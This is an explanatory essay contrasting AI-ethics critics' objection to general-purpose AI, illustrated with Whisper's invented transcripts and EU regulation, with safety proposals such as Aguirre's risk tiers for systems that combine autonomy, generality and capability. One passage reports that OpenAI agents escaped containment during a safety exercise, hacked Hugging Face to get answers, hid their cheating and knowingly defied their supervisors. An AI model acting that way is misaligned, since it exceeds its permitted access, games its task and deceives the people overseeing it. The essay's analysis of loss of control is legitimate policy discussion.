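# Generality versus autonomy as the objection to advanced AI

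## What are generality, autonomy and capability, and who objects to which?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Several of the largest AI companies have made it their goal, and two groups of critics argue that they should not. Researchers in AI ethics tend to object to the "general" part. They say that nobody can specify or test a machine meant to do everything, and that the purpose of such a machine is to replace people. Some writers on AI safety, whose main fear is that people could lose control of advanced AI, would instead forbid or restrict only systems that are at once general, highly capable and able to act on their own. How far the two groups agree depends on the differences between generality, autonomy and capability, which people don't usually separate when they talk about "advanced AI".

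### Three properties that come apart

Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do, including tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Autonomy is how far a system carries out many-step tasks or takes consequential actions without human direction or approval. Capability is how well a system performs the tasks it can do, compared with skilled people. The three have mostly developed separately in machines. People may expect them to rise together because they more or less do in humans, and a competent adult can do many kinds of work unsupervised.

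A chess program has capability but very little generality. The best ones beat every human player with moves that no human could predict, but such a program "will not generally do anything but play chess", as Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human*. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, calls capability "intelligence". A self-driving car has autonomy but little generality. It takes passengers through real traffic without a driver, but it can't help them with unrelated tasks. A chatbot that only answers has generality but little autonomy. It can help with a tax return, a poem or a broken program, but its replies have no effect in the world until the user acts on them.

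Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, put rough numbers on this. They graded four systems from 0 to 5 on several dimensions, among them autonomy and generality:

| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 2 |

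On this scale, a generality score of 1 means mastery of a single task, 3 means success across domains that draw on different cognitive abilities, and 5 would mean the entire range of human cognitive work. An autonomy score of 2 means a person must stay engaged and ready to take over, 4 means the system operates by itself in certain circumstances, and 5 means it needs no oversight.

These grades are judgements, not measurements. AlphaGo's looks odd, but the program counts as more autonomous than a chatbot because it picks its moves without asking anybody. Those moves have almost no consequences, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record separately under "efficacy", the power to affect an environment. AlphaGo gets a 1 for efficacy and the Waymo car a 4. People who worry about autonomy nearly always have the consequential kind in mind, so the car is the better example.

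The properties do depend on one another, though. *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. Measuring generality therefore requires choosing a level of capability first, and a higher level makes the same system narrower. By the paper's ratings, the chatbots of September 2023 performed as well as a typical skilled adult at short essays and simple coding, but only as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better at most other tasks. Whether those systems were "general" depends on which standard is used.

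Autonomy needs capability too, at least over long tasks. Aguirre calculates that if a job takes 20 steps and every one has to be right, a system must be about 97% reliable at each step to finish the job half the time. At 90% per step, it would finish about one time in eight. Developers therefore have to wait for reliable systems before handing over long jobs, but the calculation doesn't imply that they must hand them over once systems are reliable enough.

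### Agency, and the product around the model

People often use "agency" to mean autonomy, but agency is the pursuit of goals by planning and acting, and a system can have a good deal of it while a human approves every step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives two examples. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency because it can do very little, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background of an application, doing calculations without supervision. An agent that has many tools but stops for its user's feedback before continuing has more agency and less autonomy.

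The essay argues more broadly that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is, whatever its capability. Its running example is a request to research the use of generative AI in the United States, with the same model and tools each time and only the user's role changing. When the user is an "operator", the person plans the research while the agent suggests search queries and completes lines of code. When the user is a "consultant", the agent draws up the plan, does the reading and comes back with questions. At the highest level of autonomy, the user only observes. Morris and colleagues take a similar view of their own six levels, which run from no AI to a fully autonomous agent. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, greater capability makes the higher levels possible but doesn't determine which one people should use.

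Usage of these terms is not settled. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat both autonomy and generality as components of agency, so when someone objects to "agentic AI", it can take some reading to find out which property they object to.

Generality is ambiguous in a similar way, because a product with a limited scope can run on a general model. A pharmacy's assistant for repeat prescriptions may look as narrow as a chess program, which can only play chess, but the assistant may well use a general model with instructions and filters that keep it to the subject. Some people call the underlying models narrow too, because developers train them only to predict text. Aguirre reasonably considers this misleading, since predicting text well takes so many different abilities that this single training task produces a surprisingly general system.

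The software around a model can also add to what it does. Connecting a chat model to a browser and letting it issue commands changes its profile, although the model is the same. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that evaluators test the whole system, including built-in tools. The paper acknowledges the awkward consequence that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This matters for objections to generality. A critic who wants AI built only for stated tasks might accept the pharmacy assistant, or might reject it because nobody can fully test the model inside.

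### What people reject when they reject AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition names autonomy explicitly, sets a standard of capability with "outperform humans", and sets a standard of breadth with "most". Because it compares systems with humans at paid work, replacing workers is the obvious use, although a system could outperform workers without replacing them.

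People who oppose AGI in this sense can still disagree about almost any particular system. Someone who fears machines that act without permission might accept an equally capable one that waits for approval. Someone who thinks nobody can test a machine for "most" work has no reason to be reassured by the approval step. Someone who objects to replacement could dislike a collection of narrow tools that together do the same jobs, even though no single tool comes close to meeting the definition.

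The idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has included replacing human intelligence from the beginning. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper on military technologies by Mark Gubrud, which describes AGI as usable in essentially any operation "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same term independently in 2001 and suggested it to Ben Goertzel for a book title. The definition in that book requires some degree of "autonomous self-control".

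More recent definitions often omit autonomy. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses an educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", and scores systems from 0 to 100% with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Versatility is generality and proficiency is capability. The definition doesn't require the system to act, so in principle a machine that only answered questions could qualify, though it would fall outside OpenAI's charter definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of definitions and gives those based on superior performance a low mark because they leave unclear whether performance that a person has to elicit is enough.

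OpenAI has not kept to one wording either. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that mentions neither autonomy nor work. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the company's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, but doesn't define the term. Aguirre, by contrast, makes autonomy part of the name by reading the initials as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence". The two camps do agree that the term is vague. Aguirre and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, both cite a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI by a sum of money, $100 billion, though AI Now gives the sum as profits and Aguirre as revenue.

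Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, doubt that drafting a better definition of AGI would help, because every definition reflects a view about which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's charter favours paid work. A test that requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen favours physical skill, which Morris and colleagues do not require. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also warn that AGI's sceptics risk treating AGI as more uniform than it is.

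### The two camps

The AI-ethics critics reject AGI as a goal and stress present harms, the concentration of power and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable. The best-known statement of their case is a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres. In its abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but that nobody can appropriately test an undefined system like AGI for safety. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their alternative, the well-scoped system, which is built for a stated task and has defined inputs, outputs and conditions of use against which engineers can test it. Among the other critics, AI Now focuses more on who gains from the belief that AGI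 is close, which in its view keeps investment flowing and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 against developing fully autonomous agents, an objection to autonomy that would also apply to a fairly narrow system.

Gebru and Torres also coined the term TESCREAL for the outlook that they believe drives the pursuit of AGI. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL* page, it stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. Many people who work on AI safety come from effective altruism or longtermism, so the term places some of those who fear AGI in the same movement as those who are building it.

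The safety proposals start from the risk of losing control of AI. Aguirre's deals most explicitly with the three properties. He would prevent the development of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which he calls the "triple intersection", and above all superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, or groups of them, in nearly all domains. He wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, which stays under human control and extends human work. Unlike the well-scoped system, Tool AI may be general. This camp is also divided, since some members would prohibit only superintelligence while others think agency is dangerous in itself. Its concerns also extend beyond loss of control. Aguirre's list of dangers begins with the concentration of power in a few giant companies and the mass automation of jobs, and he expects many of the dangers to remain even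 if AI reliably does what people want.

Despite that overlap, AI Now holds that those most vocal about existential risk "have done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page accuses the movement to build AGI of using the language of safety to evade accountability.

When Aguirre published his essay in March 2025, he could still describe the triple intersection of generality, autonomy and capability as unique to humans. AI systems were capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous within a small domain. As of December 2026, the leading public models are general and highly capable, and people widely use them as agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Critics who object to one of the three properties now tend to find it in systems that also have much of the other two, so it is harder to infer their reasons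 from the systems they oppose. Do the AI-ethics critics and the supporters of the safety proposals oppose the same thing, or different properties of the same systems? Would well-scoped tools satisfy both groups?

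## Why do AI-ethics critics object to generality?

Gebru and Torres object to generality mainly because of how engineers test things. An engineer who tests a lift knows how much weight it must carry and between which floors, and can say afterwards whether it passed. In their 2024 paper, published in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that AGI gives a tester nothing comparable to work with. Their argument has four steps:

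1. Engineers can test a system for safety only if someone has specified its task, its inputs, its correct outputs and the conditions in which people will use it.
2. AGI has no such specification, because its builders intend it for any task in any setting.
3. So nobody can test AGI for safety.
4. So researchers should build well-scoped systems instead.

Gebru and Torres are concerned with current systems as well as future ones. In a passage that Jaiswal quotes, they describe systems already on sale as "unscoped and thus unsafe". They add that the developers of very large models are less likely to document their training data, or even to understand it, which leaves testers with even less information.

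The "thus" is not quite justified. If nobody can test a system, nobody knows that it is safe, but it might be safe. The practical conclusion still mostly holds, since we expect the makers of bridges and medicines to show that their products are safe before the public relies on them.

Safety researchers largely accept the first step. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses "assurance" for the whole process of finding out whether a system performs as intended, and assurance requires a specification. Developers then have to verify that the system meets the specification and validate that the specification was what people needed. *Provably safe systems* (2023), which proposes that advanced AI should come with mathematical proofs about its behaviour, holds that evaluations can reveal problems but can't prove there are none. This applies to both narrow and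 general systems, so testing can't provide certainty for either.

The second step is easier to dispute. *A Definition of AGI* lists tests that a system would have to pass, but they measure ability, and a hospital couldn't learn from a high score how often the system gets a dose wrong. A better reply is that a safety specification needn't describe everything a system is for. *Provably safe systems* suggests starting with requirements that are easy to state formally, before anyone has formalised "don't harm humans". A general system might provably obey a short list of prohibitions, and Gebru and Torres's conclusion would then no longer hold for the dangers on that list. It would still hold for everyday use, where the harm often comes from a wrong answer to a question nobody thought to list.

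### Speech recognition before and after Whisper

In a 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute, Gebru used Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, as an example of building "one giant model for everything". Whisper transcribes and translates speech, and covers 99 languages. Older speech-recognition software made mistakes, Gebru said, but it didn't make up whole passages the way Whisper does. In traditional speech recognition, the input is a recording, the output is the words in it, and everyone knows how the two should correspond. ChatGPT takes any input and can produce any output, and Gebru says that this way of building AI will never be safe because it has no well-defined task.

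The main evidence about Whisper comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed study that tested it on 13,140 short recordings of 437 people. The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a comparison group without it. The researchers ran the recordings through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May, then checked by hand the cases where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said.

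The researchers confirmed invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. Across both runs, 312 transcripts contained inventions, and the researchers classified 38% of these as harmful. Some added violence or sexual innuendo, others made up names, relationships or illnesses, and others sent the reader to a website or thanked an audience for watching. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invention that came out the same both times. Gebru's example in the interview, a remark about a necklace that turned into a killing with a "terror knife", is slightly inaccurate. The speaker in the study was talking about a boy and an umbrella, but Whisper did add the knife and the killings.

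Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable invented text. This supports Gebru's contrast, but less strongly than it might appear, because they had chosen those recordings for Whisper's failures. The result therefore doesn't show how often the other services would fail on other recordings. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time, but it no longer is. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about recognising whispered speech rather than OpenAI's model, reports that Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR produced text for 25% to 29% of recordings that contained only noise.

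OpenAI has since reduced the problem. By December 2023, Whisper invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) found that with options OpenAI had added, Whisper no longer wrote text past the end of the audio. But *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), which tests Whisper models on 1,810 clips of room tone, music and other non-speech sound, reports that Whisper still writes a sentence when nobody has spoken.

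It isn't clear that generality is to blame for any of this. Whisper turns audio into text, which is much closer to Gebru's idea of a well-defined task than what ChatGPT does. Koenecke and colleagues suspect the cause is its reliance on language modelling, the technique of predicting plausible text, but a model that only transcribed English could use the same technique. Attempts to fix the problem haven't settled the question. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a version with a narrower job, writing down exactly what a single speaker says. It produced no harmful invented text on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had flagged, although it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. But *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports cutting invented text on non-speech audio by over 80% without narrowing the task or losing accuracy on speech. The way the model generates text seems to matter more than the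 number of things it can do.

The case better supports the first step of the argument, that a test depends on what someone has specified. Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, which compares a transcript with the words the speaker said. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that this measure presupposes some words were spoken. The correct transcript of a silent recording is empty, and testing only on ordinary speech can't show whether a system gets this right. When Barański and colleagues tested non-speech audio in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), one version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of the recordings.

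Silence is common in recorded speech. In Koenecke and colleagues' recordings, speakers with aphasia were silent, or nearly so, for 41% of the time on average, compared with 15% for speakers without it. Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. A specification that covered the task, the inputs and the outputs, but not pauses, would have missed this failure, which most affects people who pause often.

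Transcription has a right answer, so researchers could find and count these failures by comparing each transcript with the recording. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage, there is no reference answer to compare with the reply. I think this is the more persuasive half of Gebru's contrast.

### What 3,000 clean tests would show

A worked example makes the problem of scope more exact. Suppose that a tester tries a system on 3,000 inputs, each drawn independently and at random, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. For *p* = 0.1% this comes to about 5%, and for any higher rate it is lower still. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. (A handy approximation for any clean run is three divided by the number of tests.)

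That figure holds only for the kind of input the tester sampled. Suppose all 3,000 were recordings of continuous speech, but 5% of the recordings people submit in practice contain no speech. If the system writes text for 40.3% of those, as Whisper did, about 2% of all transcripts will be entirely made up. That is twenty times the rate the test seemed to rule out, even though the tester's arithmetic was correct. Testers can avoid this error by sampling recordings in the proportions that occur in practice. A company that makes a dictation tool for doctors can estimate these proportions by visiting some surgeries.

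An open-ended model has no agreed population of inputs to sample. Its developer may well be able to afford three million tests, 3,000 for each of 1,000 kinds of request, but people will disagree about which kinds belong on the list and how finely to divide them, and users will come up with new ones after release. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which proposes a set of tests for AGI, acknowledges that several of its requirements cover effectively unbounded sets of cases, which no finite number of tests can fully verify, and accepts a manageable collection of cases as supporting evidence.

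Developers can partly answer this objection once a model is in use, because its users' requests form a real population. A company can sample last month's requests and estimate how often the model failed. This evidence is useful, but it comes after people have relied on the system. An average over all requests can also hide a much higher failure rate among a small group of users, and someone still has to decide what counts as a failure for each kind of request.

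Generality makes a model harder to test, but not impossible. Even a transcription tool accepts an unlimited variety of recordings, and people can still test it. A defined task helps because testers know which inputs are relevant and what a correct output looks like. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023), a policy brief whose authors include Gebru, makes a claim that is easier to defend, saying that it is difficult to ensure that such a model works for every possible use because the tasks are so general.

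Gebru also objects to some practices that developers could change immediately. In a July 2026 interview with Scientific American, she called AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said researchers neglect basics such as proper documentation and keeping test data separate from training data. Better habits would address that complaint but wouldn't supply a missing specification.

### Generality debt

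Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that generality lets a research field rely on the flexibility of its tools to postpone important engineering, scientific or social choices it ought to make. They call this "generality debt", after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. This objection does not depend on the claim that general systems are untestable.

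When Whisper is used for medical transcription, somebody has to decide what a transcript should contain when nobody is speaking, how much invented text a hospital can tolerate, and whether to keep the recording so that a doctor can check the notes against it. Gebru says the audio isn't saved in medical transcription, so nobody can check. A company building a dictation tool for doctors would face these questions early on. The developer of a general speech model like Whisper can leave them to companies that build on it, and those companies may assume that the developer has dealt with them.

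Critics object partly because researchers haven't settled what they mean by "general". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings in use, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it accepts, its performance on material absent from its training, and whether its results surprise people. Most papers that depend on the idea don't define it. This makes tests of general ability vague too. A "holistic" benchmark is usually a collection of separate narrow tests that don't always match what users need, so the score depends on which tests were included. Researchers can also use the vague term to pursue one kind of generality without justifying the choice, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard as an ethical concern.

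They make three recommendations:

- Researchers should state their scientific, engineering and social goals in highly specific terms, so that other people can judge whether a goal is worthwhile and whether anyone has reached it.
- The field should pursue many goals by many routes, and spread its computing resources more evenly among them, instead of organising itself around one.
- More communities and academic disciplines should help to set the goals, including the people who use the systems and those whom the results affect.

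Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that a better account of AGI, such as the levels that Morris and colleagues proposed, might meet their objection. But they argue that people are drawn to AGI largely because it offers a single vision for the field, which is hard to reconcile with having many specific goals. They also think that the words "general" and "intelligence" encourage hype however carefully someone defines them.

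This position is milder than Gebru and Torres's because it concerns what researchers should aim for and doesn't imply that general models are unsafe or that anyone should stop selling them. A goal can also be both specific and broad, such as accurate translation between 200 languages. And if the company that deploys a model makes the decisions that the developer postponed, it isn't obvious how much of the objection still applies.

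### Computers are general too

The same thought lies behind a common-sense reply to the argument. A laptop can run any program written for it, yet nobody wants to ban laptops even though their makers can't test every use. People decide what a laptop is for later, when they install accounting software or a game. On this view, we could treat a general model the same way and test the pharmacy's prescription assistant instead of the model inside it.

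Gebru's remarks on engineering only partly answer this. In the AI Now interview, Gebru points out that nobody designs one vehicle to carry a single person, a hundred people or helicopters over both land and sea. But computers are successfully engineered without a single purpose. Gebru's point about inputs and outputs is stronger. A processor has a manual that specifies what each instruction must do, and engineers can check the chip against it. The laptop's generality comes from combining parts whose behaviour has been specified in this way. Nobody has written a specification of which output a language model should produce for each input.

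The 2023 policy brief responds to the suggestion about deployment by arguing that a general model carries risks into every product built on it, and that companies can't effectively reduce these risks "at the application layer", in the product around the model. Its examples include models that reproduce private phone numbers or medical documents from their training data, and models that generate hate speech against minorities. The company building the product usually can't inspect the training data, and it tends to have far less money and expertise than the model's developer. According to the brief, adapting a model to a particular use can make harm harder to anticipate.

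Whisper's history only partly supports this claim. Some fixes work from outside the model. Barański and colleagues listed Whisper's most common inventions so that others can remove them from transcripts, and OpenAI added an option for skipping silence. However, the reduction of over 80% that *Calm-Whisper* reports came from changing the model. Outside researchers could do this because they had access to Whisper's internals, which customers of a closed commercial model don't have. Faults may also spread to other speech models, since *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* notes that developers have trained some on Whisper's transcripts. But this isn't inevitable, as *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that one of those models, Distil-Whisper, invents less than the original on long recordings. "Cannot be effectively mitigated" is therefore too strong as a general rule, but the brief is right that control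 over the model matters.

I think the deployment reply answers the argument from untestability, at least for products with a defined scope. The pharmacy can collect typical prescription requests, decide what counts as an error and run its 3,000 tests. It can't see or correct what the developer put into the model, which is a reason to hold the developer responsible too. The untestability argument is still mostly convincing when a company offers a chatbot to the public for any purpose.

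Gebru would not be satisfied with that division. In the AI Now interview, Gebru asks why anyone needs chatbots, and prefers small models built by organisations that choose their training data carefully, such as Te Hiku Media, which works on the Māori language.

### Generality in European law

Gebru and Torres regard an AI system's lack of scope as a reason to distrust it, but the first draft of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, would have exempted developers of such systems from most of its main duties. The European Commission's draft, published in April 2021, attached those duties to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and a model with no predetermined use didn't count as high-risk. Sarah Myers West of AI Now said in 2023 that this gap was older than ChatGPT and covered many kinds of AI "not tooled for a particular purpose", as NBC Washington's *Europe Should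 Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge* reported.

*General Purpose AI* (Muller, 2023) reports that proposals for dealing with the gap ranged from leaving general-purpose AI out of the law to giving it its own status. The Council, which represents the member states, chose to regulate it. Its text defined general-purpose AI as a system that the provider intends for widely applicable functions, such as speech recognition, translation or answering questions, and that people may use in many contexts. Under this text, developers could avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had reason to expect misuse.

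The critics responded with the policy brief of April 2023. Researchers from AI Now, DAIR, the Mozilla Foundation and elsewhere wrote it, and 57 organisations and individuals signed it, according to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. They welcomed the Council's broad definition but opposed the disclaimer, which they expected large companies to use to push responsibility onto their customers. They wanted duties to begin while a developer is still collecting data and training the model. They also warned lawmakers against writing particular benchmarks into the law, because no accepted evaluation method covers the range of possible harms.

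The Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation that Aguirre co-founded, also asked for a broad definition of general-purpose AI in *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023). It wanted the law to cover systems that can act or plan over longer periods as well, so it was already adding a concern about autonomy to the critics' concern about generality.

The EU's 2024 AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. It defines one as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other systems. This definition depends on what the model can do, whereas the Council's text depended on what the provider intended. Whisper, Gebru's example of excessive generality, may not be general enough to qualify, although the Council's text explicitly mentioned speech recognition.

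AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026* lists four basic duties that providers of general-purpose models have had under the EU AI Act since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents.

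The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order changes, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a provider €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The enforcement staff is small. According to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has 145 people, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

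The 2021 draft relied on duties for high-risk uses. These were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment delayed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. For now, the EU regulates general models more fully than most of the risky uses of them, which nearly reverses the Commission's original plan.

The critics have won the point about responsibility, since a developer can no longer avoid regulation on the grounds that its model has no stated use. But regulation doesn't adopt the fourth step of Gebru and Torres's argument, because a company may still sell a model with no particular purpose if it documents the model and, for the most capable models, manages the risks. The published summaries of training content partly answer the complaint about undocumented data, though documentation doesn't establish an agreed population of inputs to test.

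People with other worries now want the Commission to use the same powers. Days before enforcement began, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations pressing the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Touzet suggested starting with cyberattacks, and said that the Office should not ignore the possibility of people losing control of AI just because there has been no warning yet.

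## Why do safety proposals object to the combination of autonomy, generality and capability?

The main concern of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* is that people could lose control of AI, a possibility Touzet also raised. Aguirre asks governments to close the "gates" to systems in the triple intersection, because such a system could do almost any job in a person's place and because he thinks its builders could not control it.

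### What a missing property protects against

Aguirre says that software can be unpredictable in its results (like a chess program's moves), its behaviour (the sorts of things it does) and its scope (the range of subjects in which it works). Narrow AI is unpredictable only in its results, while a general system can be unpredictable in all three. Aguirre's example is GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which turned out to have abilities that its developers had neither intended nor predicted.

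A system that lacks autonomy, generality or capability leaves people with some protection. If it isn't general, people know what it can do. If it isn't autonomous and only provides information, somebody has to read an unpredictable answer and decide to act on it before it can do much harm. If it isn't very capable, people are better at the work than it is and can usually spot its mistakes or outwit it.

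The essay's rules fit this reading because they get stricter with each property a system has, though the essay doesn't set out the argument in quite this way. A chess program is far better than any human player, but it does only one thing, and a lost game hurts nobody. When a system is strong in two of the properties, people rely on a single protection and have to maintain it. A general model that gives expert advice can't act by itself, but this does little to protect users who follow the advice without reading it. An excellent self-driving car could kill someone, but it couldn't empty a bank account. A general agent that is bad at most tasks may delete the wrong files, but its owner will probably notice. A system with all three properties leaves people with none of these protections.

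Obedience makes the problem worse. Aguirre calls a system "obedient" if it does what its user wants and "sovereign" if it mainly follows its own goals and limits, ideally for everyone's benefit. He sees a tension between obedience and autonomy. The longer a system works without supervision, the more often it meets situations that its instructions don't cover, and in those situations developers would need it to care about the right things. Aguirre argues that nobody knows how to make a system care, even in theory, because training rewards what it says and does. A system could learn to behave well without caring, just as a psychopath can learn how people are supposed to behave and do so when it is useful.

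The essay cites ChatGPT's refusal to help anyone mix a poison, even an OpenAI employee, as an early case of lost control. This is a weak example, since OpenAI trained the model to refuse, and a chatbot that refuses takes no action. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were going against what their supervisors had asked. A model that could only chat couldn't have done this, and a narrow or less capable one probably wouldn't have managed it. OpenAI did discover the breach, though it took nearly two weeks, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce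 Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The incident supports the claim that autonomous, general and capable systems can get out of control, but it is much weaker evidence that people couldn't regain control.

Some of the dangers Aguirre lists, such as mass surveillance, the end of credible elections, and financial markets too fast for anyone to follow, don't involve disobedience. For each danger, Aguirre asks whether highly capable, autonomous and general AI would allow it on a new scale, whether anybody would benefit from causing it, and whether existing institutions would prevent it. If the answers are yes, yes and no, there is a problem. One of his examples is a court system in which lawsuits cost almost nothing to file. Courts cope now partly because suing somebody takes a lawyer's time. A system that could draft a claim in any field of law as well as a lawyer, and file it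 without one, would remove that limit while doing exactly what its user wanted. If a lawyer still had to read and approve each claim, most of the limit would remain.

### Counting the strong properties

An appendix to the essay turns this idea into rules. It first says when each property counts as "strong":

- **Autonomy** is strong if a system can carry out many-step tasks, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without much human oversight. It also counts as strong if someone could easily make the system do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, and GPT-4 does not.
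- **Generality** is strong if a system has a wide range of uses, performs tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not.
- **Intelligence**, or capability, is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system must do this across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold qualifies, and so does o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, but GPT-4 does not.

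Aguirre then sorts systems into five risk tiers, mostly by how many of the properties are strong. Systems in several tiers need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
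| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees the limit on risk, and proof of controllability, cybersecurity, alignment with human values, resistance to misuse and a permanent kill switch |
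| RT-4 | Above either of two limits on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Counting properties is simple, and it gives a developer a reason to leave one out. It also treats very different systems alike. A self-driving car that matches expert drivers is strong in autonomy and intelligence, which puts it in RT-2 along with a model that can give expert advice on chemistry, medicine and law to anyone who asks. The car's dangers are familiar and mostly affect people near it, while the model's dangers depend on who is asking and why. The national authority could demand more of one than of the other, but it would have to base that decision on something other than the tier.

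Aguirre's definition includes the words "could easily make the system do so," so it applies to what a system could readily become. As the Knight Institute essay showed, developers can give the same model more or less freedom to act. If a company sells a general, expert-level model as a chatbot, and a competent programmer could turn it into an agent in an afternoon, the definition counts its autonomy as strong. A company therefore couldn't move a model into a lower tier merely by removing a few tools from the product.

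The tiers also assume that a general and highly capable system can be properly tested, which the AI-ethics critics dispute. Such a system needs a safety case even if it never acts on its own. If Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can properly test a system without a defined task, its developer couldn't write an honest safety case, and many systems in RT-2 would be as unacceptable as those in RT-3.

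### Making developers pay

Aguirre would also apply strict liability to building and running AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Injured people would have to prove that the activity caused their injury, but they would not have to prove that somebody was careless, as they usually do under fault-based liability. American courts apply strict liability to activities that stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out, such as blasting with explosives. The liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could claim the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence.

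Developers could avoid the strictest rules through "safe harbours", conditions under which the ordinary rules still apply. A system would qualify if it is weak (below expert level at its intended tasks), narrow or passive. It would also qualify if it uses comparatively little computation, or if its developer can show that it is safe and controllable. One safe harbour is enough, so the strictest rules would apply only to systems that combine autonomy, generality and capability.

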